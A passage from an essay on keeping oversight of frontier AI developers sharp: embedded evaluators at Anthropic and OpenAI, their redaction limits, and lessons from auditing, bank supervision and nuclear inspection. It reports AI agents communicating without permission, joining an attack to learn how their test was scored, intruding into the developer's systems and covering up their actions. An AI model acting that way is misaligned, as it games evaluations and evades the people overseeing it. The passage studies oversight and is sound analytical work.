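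Finally, outsiders can investigate after an incident. By then they know which decisions mattered and can look for the records behind them, but the harm has already occurred.

### Who controls access and publication

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

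METR's first big report after this announcement shows how much redaction can matter. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

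This estimate matters because it is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, although the baselines differ. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. It said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster.

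METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain what was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is better only if METR's judgement has drifted less.

In September, Altman also promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table compares some of the two companies' terms.

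| Assessor | Length and subject | Who decides what it sees | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks on how far AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI agrees the limits, and METR sets priorities within them | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
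| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months on whether models secretly undermine safeguards | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | Also needs OpenAI to confirm what employees say, unless it can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | OpenAI | Also can't publish results about internal-only models |

Goodfire's work is different, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

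Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which the public has no other way to learn about, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

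The restrictions on conversations with staff matter most for detecting erosion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI with the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the rule on what the team may publish from these conversations. If an engineer told the team, "We used to stop for that alert, and now we just log it," Apollo could not publish the remark unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it another way, though it could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

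Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. She argued in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders because they "tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

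Besides avoiding embarrassment, a developer has security reasons to limit outside access. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year. It believes the attackers saw no sensitive information, but each additional group with access to an unreleased model gives attackers another way to steal it.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies could therefore hire auditors before agreeing on the standards the auditors might apply. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes that the accord behind these deadlines is not binding, so the companies could also back out.

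### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the best public example of what outsiders can learn at short notice. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety research group, study how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in unusual detail.

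The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. If they had stopped as planned, they would have seen only OpenAI's initial selection, about a fifth of the records.

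The investigators never received some data. The records lacked exact times for each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct them, and most records were missing a small part of the agent's activity. The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could request data and spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

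The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of computing. They caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

Despite these limits, the team gave the public an account that did not come from OpenAI alone. It counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack, and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. It estimated that its data covered a bit over 90% of the relevant messages. OpenAI used the team's findings in its own report, which the team did not see before publication and did not check.

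The scope excluded most of what would help test the claim about insiders. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs that staff saw in late May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its investigation were out of scope. The team could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why staff let the evaluation continue.

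METR has since sought access that would fill some of these gaps. In October it urged developers to treat the tools that record AI behaviour as critical to security, because models have begun to cover up what they do. It also proposed another test of OpenAI's monitoring, and the company has agreed in principle. The November agreement lets METR run versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read the monitoring records, instead of relying on files selected after an accident. None of this would let METR study how staff decide whether an alert matters.

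### How outsiders drift

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But an assessor with an employee's access, who works in the same office and uses the same unreleased models for a year, may come to share the staff's idea of what is normal.

Outside evaluators who never work from a developer's office also see new models one after another. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least 15 evaluations, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Someone who worked on all of them has seen progress in smaller steps than most of the public has.

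If people adapt each time they encounter a new model, assessors could stay alert by visiting less often. In the earlier example, the felt gap settled at about 2.3 points for an insider who sees twelve versions a year, but it would settle at 14 points for an assessor who visits every six months. Nobody has tested whether adaptation works this way. An assessor who visits rarely will also miss things.

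METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a compromise between having assessors constantly present and testing a model once before launch. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically rather than wait for a release. The companies still had to approve any non-public information METR disclosed.

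Nuclear regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and normally moves them after seven years at most to protect their objectivity. Inspectors who see the same managers every day may come to trust those managers too much. The seven-year limit is based on judgement rather than experiment, and each new inspector has to learn how the plant works.

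Seven years may be far too long. David Beim led a 2009 review of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in which one person recalled seeing "capture" set in within three weeks of starting work. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that tenure limits can't be the only protection.

Financial auditing offers better evidence, because researchers can check whether an auditor warned that a company was in trouble. Peter Carey and Roger Simnett (2006) studied Australian audits from 1995 and found that partners who had audited the same client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. However, they found no sign that long service increased suspicious accounting adjustments.

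New auditors make mistakes too. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan (2002) found that auditors of American companies that went bankrupt had more often failed to give a warning if they were in their first years with the client. They measured the audit firm's tenure, whereas Carey and Simnett measured the individual partner's. Both findings could be true if a firm needs time to learn where to look for problems while an individual gradually becomes less willing to acknowledge them. If so, an AI evaluator could work with the same developer for many years, keeping its records and methods, but regularly replace the people it sends.

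Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) tested that kind of rotation in China, where the rules require individual partners to hand over clients. Auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Newcomers may notice errors that their predecessors accepted, and people who expect a successor to check their work may be more careful. Because the rules set the timing, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of auditors who happened to stay or leave. However, it concerns errors in accounts rather than judgements of danger.

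An examiner's ratings can depend on their employer as well as their tenure. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, and Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners seemed to be more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. The study found no evidence that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Assessors can therefore judge the same institution differently without corruption, and alternating between two kinds of assessor may help each correct the other.

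### Dependence and shared blind spots

An outsider with a fresh perspective may still avoid conclusions that would lose her access. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a related problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

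The researchers made all these changes together, so we can't tell how much each one helped. Still, the old system in Gujarat resembles the plan for AI companies to hire their own safety auditors. The companies could instead follow the new system by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. It still needs their permission to return. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report. They stand by its main conclusions. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have less need to worry about this because the law guarantees them access.

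Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the industry, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Commercial links can also be close. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's protocols do include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

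Some overlap in background between outside assessors and a developer's staff is hard to avoid, because few people can find a subtle fault in a frontier model and many of them have worked with or alongside its developers. But this overlap reduces the value of a second opinion. Suppose a developer's staff would miss 20% of serious dangers, and so would an outside assessor. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But suppose each still misses 20% overall, and 10% of dangers lie in a blind spot they share, perhaps because they learned from the same people. If their other mistakes are independent, both will miss about 11%, and adding more assessors with the same blind spot cannot bring the figure below 10%.

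These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a developer would benefit from outsiders whose training, as well as employer, differs from its staff's. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. People from nuclear safety or accident investigation would share fewer of the staff's assumptions but would need longer to understand the models.

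### Imagining failure before it happens

A developer can also create some distance without bringing in outsiders. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article, arguing that it makes doubts easier to voice. At an AI developer, staff could imagine that a model has caused a disaster six months after release and explain how. This exercise gives them no reason to treat the previous model as safe, unlike the usual practice of comparing the new model with it.

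A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations for an outcome when they treated it as certain, and that placing it in the past or the future made little difference. Klein cited the study as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for outcomes, but it didn't measure whether people's reasons were correct.

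Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem more directly by asking people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic at a university. Confidence in the plan fell more among those who did a premortem than among those who listed its strengths and weaknesses, or only its weaknesses. This effect is in the direction needed to counter erosion, but the study did not show that the less confident people were more accurate. If the plan was good, the premortem may have made their judgement worse. We also do not know whether the effect would persist in a tenth premortem in two years, when staff had become used to imagining disasters that never came.

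### Real and assigned disagreement

Managers sometimes ask one member of a group to argue against its plan as a "devil's advocate". Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) compared this with real disagreement among 201 employees and managers, who made decisions in groups of three. In some groups, everyone initially preferred the same option, and in others one person preferred a different one. The researchers also told some groups to use a devil's advocate. Groups that agreed from the start looked mostly for information that supported their choice. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made people less confident.

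In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, a person who sincerely disagreed prompted better and more original thinking than someone assigned to play devil's advocate. People may take an objection less seriously when they know the speaker doesn't believe it. They may also feel, after listening to a devil's advocate, that they have already considered the other side. Assigned dissent is still better than none for some purposes. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that groups with a devil's advocate tended to make better decisions than those that only received an expert's recommendation.

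These studies measured how people searched for information and solved problems, not how dangerous they thought something was. Even so, they suggest that an AI developer would gain more by including worried employees in release decisions than by asking a calm colleague to sound worried. As worried employees leave, resident assessors who sincerely disagree could take their place, but only if the developer lets them into the meetings where releases are decided.

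### Rotating staff

Andrew Hertzberg, Jose Liberti and Daniel Paravisini (2010) studied an Argentine bank that normally moved its loan officers to new clients after three years. As the handover approached, officers reported more bad news about their clients, and their reports became more accurate. They apparently wanted to disclose problems before a successor discovered them.

This suggests that rotation can improve reporting even if it doesn't change what people perceive, because the officers probably already knew some of the bad news. At an AI developer, rotation could therefore help managers learn about risks that staff see but don't mention. It might also restore staff's sense of danger, but this is less certain. People's responses to repeated warnings can recover after a break, so someone who reviews alerts for three months and then does other work might return more attentive. But newcomers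 can also inherit a lenient standard from their colleagues.

A developer could test whether veteran reviewers are calmer about alerts because they know more or because they have grown used to them. It could give the same old alerts to veterans and to newcomers who do not know how the company handled them. If the newcomers rate the alerts as more dangerous, the developer could give them all the technical evidence the veterans have, but not the veterans' verdicts, and ask again. If the difference disappears, the veterans were calmer because they knew more. If it remains, habituation is the likelier explanation.
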